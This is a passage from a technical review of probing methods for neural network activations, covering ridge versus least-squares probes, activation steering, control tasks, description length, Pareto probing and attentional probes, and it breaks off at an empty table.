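Testing on held-out data would have exposed only one of the two faulty probes. For Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. For the toy transformer, however, the least-squares probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, although the direction it found had almost no effect on the output.

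These results do not show that the models ignore the features. Emneby and colleagues chose years of birth because earlier research had already found a direction that changes Llama's answers. The least-squares probe detected a feature that the model uses, but its weight vector pointed almost entirely in other directions. The formula for w shows that as λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances c. Haufe and colleagues' method of converting the least-squares weights into an activation pattern gives the same direction, so ridge regression moves a probe's weights towards that pattern. Too strong a penalty made interventions worse again, so the activation pattern was not the best direction to intervene on either.

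The evidence comes from one small transformer and one language model, and the theory does not cover logistic probes, which are most of the probes used in practice. Even the best direction in Llama only about halved the intervention error. Emneby and colleagues still recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions when the aim is to find a direction that the network uses.

### When steering fails

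Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use it to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on multiple-choice medical questions. The model sometimes gave a wrong answer to a question that it got right in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls this overthinking and trained a linear probe to distinguish it from other kinds of failure. The probe was right 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the more common label, so the signal was reliable but weak.

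Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the residual stream, including the probe's own weights and the average difference between activations on correct answers and on failures. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. With vectors matched to the type of failure, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). The vectors did change many answers, between 38 and 56 per cent in the three conditions Liu examined more closely, but they made correct answers wrong at least as often as they fixed wrong ones.

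The model may still use the activations along these directions. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu also found that the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with the one that separates right answers from wrong ones in general, so the model may need it for reasoning. However, when the removal was adjusted for correlations in the activations, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

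The timing of the signal may help explain why steering failed. The probe read the activations at the end of a finished answer. A probe on the activations just before the answer began was right only 54.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The signal could therefore be a consequence of the mistake, in which case changing it would not correct the mistake. The label also identifies a type of mistake but not the correct option, so there is little reason to expect the same vector to fix every question. A small nonlinear network that adjusted the activations separately for each input did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

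A study of robots offers more precise terms for such results. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, call a feature weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe remains accurate when researchers change the part of the input that determines the feature. It is steerable if changing the probe's reading makes the model act as though the feature itself had changed. To raise the reading by δ, they add

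δw / ‖w‖²

to the activations, where w is the probe's weight vector.

In π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, a linear probe at the first layer of the language model explained 95 per cent of the variance in the fraction of the task that remained. But the probe's output hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, such as an apple instead of a pear. The probe had probably learned to recognise from the images how far a familiar movement had gone, which correlates with progress as long as the robot is doing the task it was told to do.

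At a later layer, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe on examples whose instructions named the wrong object, and they labelled these examples as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but it explained only 33 per cent of the variance on ordinary examples. They describe the feature as strongly decodable on this basis, but the evidence is weaker than their own definition requires because they trained the probe on the same kind of change that they used to test it.

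Bhardwaj and colleagues used the first probe in their steering experiment. They moved its reading forward by a fifth of the task, but probes at later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable. However, the experiment covered only five demonstrations and used a probe that did not account for the instruction, so it provides little evidence about whether the model represents progress along some other direction or computes it in a later layer.

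Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a feature. The vector may point in the wrong direction, as with the least-squares probes, or the researcher may have added it at the wrong layer or time. The network may also hold a second copy of the feature that the intervention does not change. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set a validity check for its steering method in advance, and drew no causal conclusion in either direction when the method failed the check.

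Successful steering is better evidence, but it also needs checks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) interprets an effect only if the model still gives a valid true-or-false answer, because an intervention that disrupts the output altogether gives no information about a particular feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that steering may change several features at once or work through pathways largely unrelated to the model's normal mechanism.

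### Unused but still usable

A feature that a network does not use may still be usable. BERT's output layer receives the whole activation vector and could respond to phrase boundaries if it had different weights. Similarly, in the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained on strings, the layer after the probed activations received all of them and could have learned to detect the letter c, but the training task did not require it. These cases show that a network does not necessarily use a feature that a probe can decode, but they do not show that such a feature is unusable.

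The second inference fails when no downstream part of the network or brain could compute the probe's weighted sum. In the counting transformers, the output layer may read only the token that gathers the result, as is common in such models. If so, nothing reads the object tokens after the last layer, and the network cannot use the count that a probe decodes from them. The same problem arises with a decoder that combines sensors from all over the head, and perhaps with one that relies on a bias spread across V1.

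The least-squares probe on the toy transformer is a borderline case. A single component, with a standard deviation of about a billionth, held 92 per cent of the probe's squared weight. The next layer receives that component, so in principle it could compute the same sum. But the probe's weights would have to be roughly 20,000 times larger than the ridge probe's to produce outputs with the same spread, and small rounding errors could exceed the variation in the smallest components. A layer with weights of ordinary size could use the feature through the ridge probe's direction, but could not match the extra accuracy of the least-squares probe.

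A trained network whose weights stay fixed cannot use a feature that none of those weights read. But researchers often want to know whether a feature could be used after the weights change, since synapses change with learning and engineers fine-tune networks for new tasks. A better test for this purpose is to keep the activations fixed and train the next component, with its real inputs and limits, on a task that requires the feature. If the component learns the task, the feature is usable by that component, whether or not the original network used it.

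An outside classifier can also use a feature whether or not the network itself does. Liu trained a separate probe to estimate whether an answer was correct. When the system withheld the 40 per cent of answers that this probe rated least likely to be correct, accuracy on the rest was 72.3 per cent, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their first progress probe to detect when a robot had stopped advancing, and found it competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures.

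## What does a more expressive probe add, and what does it cost?

In Othello-GPT, an MLP probe identified black and white discs that a linear probe missed. But success with a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the network, because the probe may compute the feature itself from activations that merely identify the input. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they use probes to answer different questions.

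### Two questions about the same activations

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether a probe that labels parts of speech accurately shows that the network encodes them, or has "just learned the task". They point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They therefore prefer probes that do well on the real task but would do badly on an arbitrary one.

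Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice as a false dichotomy. For them, the aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations R and a feature T. Any probe q gives a lower bound,

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where H_q(T|R) is the probe's expected loss in bits. The bound gets tighter as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones, so a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex. In English, for example, the part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits about it.

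But Pimentel and colleagues also show that mutual information is a poor way to judge a network. As with decoding from the retina, a perfect probe could recover everything the sentence itself reveals about grammar if BERT's vectors differ for every input, so its score would describe the language rather than BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues used probes that were far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. If BERT's vectors also identify the word, they must hold at least as much information as fastText's, yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of 11 languages. Each estimate came from the best of 50 MLPs, so even this serious attempt to measure total information partly measured how easily a probe could learn to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should define ease of extraction more carefully.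 V-information does this by specifying the family of probes.

The strongest possible probe is the right choice for testing whether information is present. Testing whether that information is usable requires a limited probe and a way to tell how much of its success comes from the probe itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the inputs and possible answers of the real task but makes the answers arbitrary. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

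They trained probes on 39,832 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
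| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags could easily come from the MLP's greater ability to memorise words. But the linear probe also memorised a great deal, since it has about 46,000 weights (1,024 inputs times 45 possible tags). Limiting it to rank 10, so that it first reduces the activations to ten weighted sums, barely lowered its score on the real tags.

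Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer sentences worked better. An MLP probe therefore doesn't need hundreds of hidden units.

The linear form did less well at predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The closest equivalent to a linear probe for this task is a bilinear one, which combines the two words' vectors through a single matrix. It was right 89.0 per cent of the time, while an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity, the MLP still scored higher, at 92.8 per cent against 91.0. They infer that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function, and accept that a researcher might choose an MLP to extract it.

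### What selectivity leaves open

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. Each word has a fixed control tag, so any activations that identify the word also determine its tag. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. The whole gain in selectivity came from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2 per cent on the first layer to 65.2 per cent on the second. A layer could therefore be more selective just because words are harder to identify from it, even if parts of speech are no easier to read.

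*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone because the labels are random.

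Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best solution is then a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though knowing a language requires a lot of memorising. This objection is fair if the aim is to label words well, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether the network has already grouped words by part of speech, because a probe that memorises each word separately can succeed even if the network hasn't.

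*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on something else. The activations may still contain the feature. A control task is most informative when it reproduces the shortcut that could explain the result.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designed its controls in this way. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position predicts success as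 well as before but nothing else does. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks successes above failures, and guessing scores 0.5.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needed far more training data or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating probing as sending a message. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

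If Alice and Bob shared a trained probe p, Alice could send Bob the label y for activations x in −log₂ p(y|x) bits. But Bob does not have the probe, and Alice must also count the bits needed to describe it, because a complicated probe might have memorised every label.

The online code solves this by letting Bob train the same probe himself. Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's form, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

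L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next block.

Suppose Alice has 800 yes-or-no labels to send. The table compares a feature the probe learns quickly with one it learns slowly.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, learned quickly | Bits per label, learned slowly |
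|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 180 | 350 |

If a probe trained on all 800 labels has a loss of 0.1 bits per label for both features, its final score doesn't distinguish them. If Bob already had that probe, he would need only 80 bits to recover the labels. Voita and Titov count the rest of the online code as the length of the model's description, which is 100 bits for the first feature and 270 for the second. The measure therefore captures how much data and complexity a probe needs to extract a feature, rather than whether it can.

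They also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to send, and training removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels. The two codes gave similar results on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table shows results for the online code.

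| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (per cent) | Accuracy, control tags (per cent) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. This is unsurprising, because the random tag depends only on the word, while the real one may also depend on the sentence. But the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode, presumably because the probe had to learn each word's tag separately, whereas similar words tend to share their real tags. In eight of ten versions of the probe, accuracy on the word vectors ranked the two tasks in the wrong order, which code length never did.

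The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. On ELMo's first layer, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Code length still depends on which probe Alice and Bob agree to use. If it is linear, the labels for a feature stored as the XOR of two bits will never compress, however many Bob receives. Code length also depends on how fast the probe learns from these labels. A later layer of the network learned its weights from far more text and with a different objective, so a feature that takes a probe many labels to learn may still be easy for that layer to read. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

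### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and complexity into a single number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the variational code's trade-off between the two depends on assumptions about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can choose those assumptions to favour a particular probe. They instead keep the two quantities separate, training many probes on each set of activations and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

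Suppose that a very simple probe reaches 85 per cent accuracy on activations A and 70 per cent on activations B, while a complex probe reaches 90 per cent on A and 97 per cent on B. The two frontiers cross, so neither set of activations is better at every level of probe complexity. The area under a frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the area without the curve because this again reduces the analysis to one number.

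They measure the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). To compare probes of different kinds, they train each one on shuffled labels and measure how many labels it can memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle the labels separately for every occurrence of a word, so the probe has no consistent rule to learn, and they score it on its training data.

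Their results show why simplicity alone is a bad criterion. One-hot vectors, which identify the word and contain nothing else, beat BERT at part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish for linear probes of any nuclear norm. The comparison may have understated the complexity of the one-hot probes, because training adjusted the one-hot word vectors along with the probe but left BERT's fixed. The task also contributed to the result, because looking up each word's tag in the training data already gives 86 per cent accuracy in English, which leaves little for context to add.

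BERT had a clear advantage on the harder task of predicting a sentence's whole grammatical tree, with a hypervolume in English of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Restricting the probe therefore can't make a task a useful test if the task hardly requires the network's processing, and what looks like a failure of the probe may be a poor choice of feature.

### Three ways to look for an answer

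In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) applied a series of increasingly flexible decoders to six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged the activations at the end of prompts that included worked examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without any. Adding this vector to the residual stream made the base Llama-3.1-8B model name the right capital 88 per cent of the time.

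Nadaf then tested whether the answer could be decoded from prompts without examples or an added vector. The first decoder was the logit lens, which reuses the model's unembedding and so has no weights to train. The second was a tuned lens, which first corrects for differences between the layer being decoded and the last one. Nadaf's version only rescales each activation entry and adds a constant to it. The third was an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units, trained on some of the words in each task and tested on others.

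A decoder succeeded if the right token was among its top ten choices at least 10 per cent of the time at its best layer. The MLP also had to beat a control with shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. The 12 tasks and six models gave 72 combinations.

| Least flexible decoder that succeeded | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The breakdown may not be exact, because Nadaf lists one case twice, as the tuned lens's only success and as one of the MLP's five. That case is finding a word's first letter with the instruction-tuned Llama.

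On the task of naming an object's usual colour, the MLP did no better than the control. The MLP's top ten included the right colour 82 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the control scored 88 to 99 per cent. There are so few common colours that a probe can ignore the object, list the most frequent ones and almost always be right. Without the control, Nadaf would have wrongly concluded that the MLP could decode the colour in all six models.

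The same control makes the five complete failures less informative than they seem, because three of them are also for object colour. If guessing common colours scores 88 per cent, even a perfect probe can have a selectivity of only 12 points, and if guessing scores more than 95 per cent, no probe can pass. Scoring only the probe's first choice would have left more room to detect a real signal.

A fourth failure involves synonyms. The MLP learned from about 70 words and then had to name synonyms for new words. Many of those synonyms had probably never appeared as answers in training. The logit lens doesn't have this problem because the unembedding already covers every token.

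The MLP's five successes do not show that the answers were encoded nonlinearly either. In the clearest case, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the MLP identified a word's first letter 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for the control and 8.1 per cent for the logit lens. Nadaf concludes that the information was nonlinearly encoded, but did not test an ordinary linear probe, which can learn to read any direction and might have done as well as the MLP. The logit lens reads only the directions the model uses to output tokens, and this tuned lens can't rotate the activations to align other directions with those.

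The activations may also not have contained the answer yet. Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions that later layers carry out, not as answers. If so, a model might work out the capital only after receiving the vector, and decoders applied to prompts without the vector would have no answer to find. The scoring also favoured steering, which usually counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the decoders had to identify a specific token.

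### When boosted trees find what a linear probe does not

Probes can also disagree in a different way when a researcher first tries to remove a feature. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. He wanted to know how much they represent about a molecule's geometry (the arrangement of its atoms) apart from its composition (the elements it contains). Many properties depend on both, so he tried to remove composition before probing.

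For each of 2,000 small molecules, he described the composition by the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, together with the number of atoms. He used least squares to predict the activations X from these numbers Z, then kept only what the prediction missed:

X_residual = X − Zβ.

To check the removal, Steier probed the residual for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. He scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for always guessing the average. Ridge regression scored about −0.003. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the six networks he reports.

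Steier calls the boosted trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for activations treated this way. He explains that the two kinds of probe score differently because least squares removes only the linear part of the relationship between composition and activations. To see how much can remain, suppose that a composition variable z is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a unit's activation is z³. The best linear prediction of the activation is 3.4z.

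| z | Activation z³ | Linear prediction 3.4z | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −6.8 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The residual is uncorrelated with z, so a linear probe for z scores 0. But each value of z leaves a different residual, so the information about z is still there, and a decision tree with three thresholds recovers z perfectly.

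The ridge result was also almost guaranteed. Average atomic mass is the sum of each element's fraction times its atomic mass, so it is an exact linear function of the numbers that Steier removed. Least squares leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every such function in the data used for the fit. The near-zero score confirms that the linear removal worked, but it can't show that all information about composition is gone.

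The main mistake is therefore treating a linear removal as a complete one. The trees' score would be misleading as a measure of geometry, but it would correctly indicate that the residual still contains composition. Switching to a linear probe does not fully solve the problem. In the example, a linear probe could perfectly predict any property proportional to z³ − 3.4z, although that property depends only on composition. The same could happen with a real chemical property, and a researcher would mistake the result for geometry. Steier acknowledges that his residual contains more than three-dimensional structure.

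Whether the leftover information matters depends on which component uses the residual. A component that only forms weighted sums of the residual could not recover average atomic mass from it, so the ridge score is a good measure of what that component can recover. A component with nonlinear units might recover it, as the trees did, and the removal would then have failed for that component.

Another of Steier's tests avoids the problem by holding composition constant. He trained a linear classifier to pick which of two molecules with the same formula but different structures had the larger gap between two electron energy levels. The classifier was right 94.6 per cent of the time with the residual from PaiNN, one of the networks, and 52.5 per cent with the part of the activations predicted from composition. Since both molecules in a pair contain the same atoms, even a nonlinear probe can't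 identify the one with the larger gap from composition alone.

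## How should a researcher choose and justify the limit on a probe?

The better choice between ridge regression and boosted trees as a probe for Steier's molecules depended on what he wanted to know about them. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova and colleagues argue that the goal of any study should determine the limit on its probe, and that researchers should state that goal openly.

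### Five goals and the probes they call for

Ivanova and colleagues list five goals. Some call for a decoder and others for an encoding model, which predicts activations from features.

| Goal | Kind of model | Limit on expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a feature is predictable | Decoder | None |
| Compare sets of features | Usually an encoding model | None in principle, but a limit often makes the comparison more informative |
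| Guide an intervention | Either | None in principle |
| Find out whether a feature is usable | Decoder | The operations of the reader |
| Discover how a system organises a feature | Either | The form that the hypothesis specifies |

In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues show that prediction by itself gives no theoretical reason to limit a decoder. Their example is a doctor who wants to predict from a brain scan whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within a year. Any function that predicts accurately for new patients will do, although a simpler one may work better if there are few scans to learn from.

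Comparing sets of features requires more care because a richer set will usually fit better. A list of every letter in every word of a sentence would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than a list of grammatical labels, but this would reveal little about what the activations represent. Limiting the probe to linear functions does not solve this problem, so the two sets also have to be similar in size and detail.

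For interventions, the probe only has to find a feature that affects the model's output when changed. Ivanova and colleagues noted in 2021 that simpler probes might be more likely to find such features, but that nobody had shown this systematically. The later experiments on years of birth in Llama suggest that linearity alone is not enough, because the least-squares probe, a linear probe, was useless for intervention.

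When a researcher uses a probe to discover structure, the limit on the probe is the hypothesis being tested. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) tests whether a linear map can arrange the words of a sentence so that the distances between them reflect the sentence's grammatical tree. If a simple map works, that is an interesting discovery about the activations, whether or not any part of the network computes the map.

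Of the five goals, only usability requires the probe to imitate a reader. A linear probe may suit several of the other goals, but the reasons it suits them do not support a claim about usability.

### Complexity as a matter of degree

Researchers rarely know enough about how later brain areas read a signal to build a probe that imitates them. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues propose reporting how complex a model has to be to predict the feature, instead of choosing between "linear" and "nonlinear". They suggest that the simpler the successful model is, the more likely later areas are to use the feature. This is a rough guide at best, since a linear probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse.

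They discuss three measures of complexity. The simplest is the number of free parameters, which researchers often combine with accuracy in a single score such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 examples, an extra parameter has to make the data about 32 times more probable to be worth adding.

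Parameters are easy to count, but probes with the same number of parameters can differ in important ways. A decoder that uses only 10 of 500 neurons and one that uses all 500 both start with 500 weights, although the first is a far more plausible model of a neuron with few inputs. The parameter count also doesn't measure expressivity. The rule "answer yes if sin(ax) is positive" has one parameter, a, but it can fit any set of labels on suitably chosen values of x.

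Description length, the second measure, can distinguish the sparse decoder from the dense one because a weight of zero takes few bits to describe. But it depends on assumptions about which weights are likely, and there may be no natural choice of assumptions. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues criticised this weakness in *Pareto Probing*.

The third measure is sample complexity, the number of training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers can estimate it by training on more and more data and plotting the accuracy. They can use the curve to compare models of any design and to help judge whether a model failed because the hypothesis was wrong or because the dataset was too small. But sample complexity does not necessarily reflect how wide a range of functions the model could learn.

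None of these measures depends on what the reader can compute. An attention head can multiply a number from one position by a number from another in a single step, which a linear probe cannot do. And a weighted sum of sensor readings from all over the scalp is a simple function, but no brain area can compute it. Graded complexity is therefore most useful when the reader is unknown. A researcher who knows the reader's design can build a probe with the same design.

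### A probe with the reader's design

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that to estimate how much information a component could extract, a researcher should use a probe with the same architecture as that component. For the last layer of an image classifier, this is the linear probe that Alain and Bengio used, but other components call for a different probe.

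They applied the principle to attention heads and grammar. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that read several tokens at once, so they are a natural place for a model to use the grammatical links between words. The task was to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links every word except the root to the word it depends on. In "Dogs bark", "bark" is the root and "dogs" depends on it.

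Their attentional probe computes attention weights from a layer's activations in the same way as one of the model's own heads. Its query and key vectors have 64 numbers each, as the model's do, but the matrices that produce them start with random values and learn from labelled trees. The probability of a tree is then

q(tree) = the product of the weights on its links / the sum of the same product over all possible trees.

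Suppose the probe gives "dogs" a weight of 0.7 on "bark" and 0.2 on an added root symbol, and gives "bark" a weight of 0.8 on the root symbol and 0.1 on "dogs". The correct tree has "bark" at the root, and the product of its weights is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The only other tree has "dogs" at the root, and its product is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probe therefore gives the correct tree a probability of 0.56/0.58, or about 0.97, and its loss is about 0.05 bits.

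Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on English. To estimate the total information about a sentence's syntax tree, they trained 50 parsers more powerful than the attentional probe and used the best one, which gave 31.2 bits for an average sentence. The table compares this estimate with the amount of information the probe extracted.

| Model | Best layer | Information extracted (bits) | Share of the total (per cent) |
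|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90 |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89 |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82 |

The probe also extracted most of the available information from a multilingual BERT on Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but not from an untrained network with the same architecture. Training had therefore put the activations into a form from which an attention head could recover grammar.

A second probe had an unjustified limit. It used the same matrix for queries and keys, as earlier structural probes did, so the score for any two words was the same in both directions. A real attention head has no such restriction and can score "dogs" and "bark" differently depending on which word is the query and which is the key. The restricted probe extracted at most 23 bits in English, five fewer than the attentional probe, so a researcher who used it alone would have underestimated what attention heads could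 extract.

The attentional probe computes attention weights as a real head does, but it also compares all possible trees, which a head never does. That comparison helps the probe by ruling out sets of links that do not form a tree. The 28 bits therefore measure what someone who knows the rules of dependency trees could recover from a head's weights.

Pimentel and colleagues also tried BERT's own attention heads with their pretrained weights. None produced attention weights that closely resembled dependency trees. BERT might still use grammar by spreading it over several heads that each follow only some kinds of link. But the experiment shows only that a head could extract most of the tree, and they leave open whether BERT's heads do so. They describe the extractable information as an upper bound on what a component actually extracts, and say that nobody knows how close the bound is.

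### Same architecture, different weights

A newly trained copy of a component may learn to extract a feature that the original cannot. Suppose an attention head receives two independent activations, x₁ and x₂, and its value path passes on x₁ and discards x₂. If the feature depends only on x₂, the head cannot transmit it. A copy with new weights can learn to pass on x₂ and score perfectly.

The architectural bottleneck principle tests whether a component with a given architecture could learn to use the feature, for example through fine-tuning. To find out what a trained component can already extract, the researcher should freeze its weights and train only a simple readout of its output.

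The result may be too optimistic even as a prediction about fine-tuning. The copy can use all 64 numbers in each query and key for a single feature, but a head in a working network may need some of them for other purposes.

Imitating the reader also becomes less practical as the reader gets larger. In an appendix, Pimentel and colleagues divide a probe's loss on test data into four parts:

test loss = H(Y|X) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

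H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that would remain for an unlimited probe. The limit on the probe adds ε₁, imperfect training adds ε₂, and the finite test set adds an error, ε₃. Only ε₁ reflects the reader's design. For a single attention head, ε₂ should be fairly small. For a probe as large as BERT, ε₂ could easily exceed ε₁, and the score would then mostly reflect how well training went.

Imperfect training also weakens the claim to an upper bound, because it makes the estimate too low. A component could in principle extract more than a badly trained copy of it does.

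### Naming the model, location, feature and dataset

Researchers often justify using linear probes on one model or layer by citing results from another. Lee and colleagues criticise this habit in their survey of the linear representation hypothesis. They counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. If the hypothesis is false for the layer and feature being studied, the observations remain valid, but the reason for choosing a linear method becomes weaker.

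They therefore want every claim of linear representation to name the model, the location of the activations, the feature and the dataset. In their proposed definition, a feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and constants b such that

the average of ℓ(Wx + b, y) over the dataset ≤ ε,

where x is the activation vector, y is the correct value of the feature, ℓ is a measure of error and ε is the largest average error that the researcher will accept. The researcher has to state ℓ and ε too, so "linearly represented" cannot mean 99 per cent accuracy in one study and 70 per cent in another without readers noticing.

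Each of these details can change the answer. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" in one test, but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. One study uses "gender" to mean the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while another uses it to mean bias in sentences about nurses, so evidence from the first study doesn't apply to the second.

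The definition covers whether a linear function can predict a feature, and Lee and colleagues add a separate condition for whether the model uses it. A claim that the feature is usable falls between the two and also needs to specify what would read the feature.

### Grammatical number and four readers

Language models must track whether a noun is singular or plural to choose the right verb, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues traced how pythia-1b, a small open language model, does this (*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, 2026). They found that an attention head in layer 13 of the model's 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15, was especially important.

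Suppose a linear probe uses the activations for the subject, "key" or "keys", as they enter layer 13, and predicts almost perfectly whether the subject is singular or plural. The test set should contain nouns that were not in the training set, because otherwise the probe could memorise which nouns are plural. What the result shows about usability depends on the reader, the part of the model that uses these activations. In the table, x is the vector that reaches the reader after normalisation, u is a set of trained weights and c is a constant.

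| Reader | Functions | Control | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
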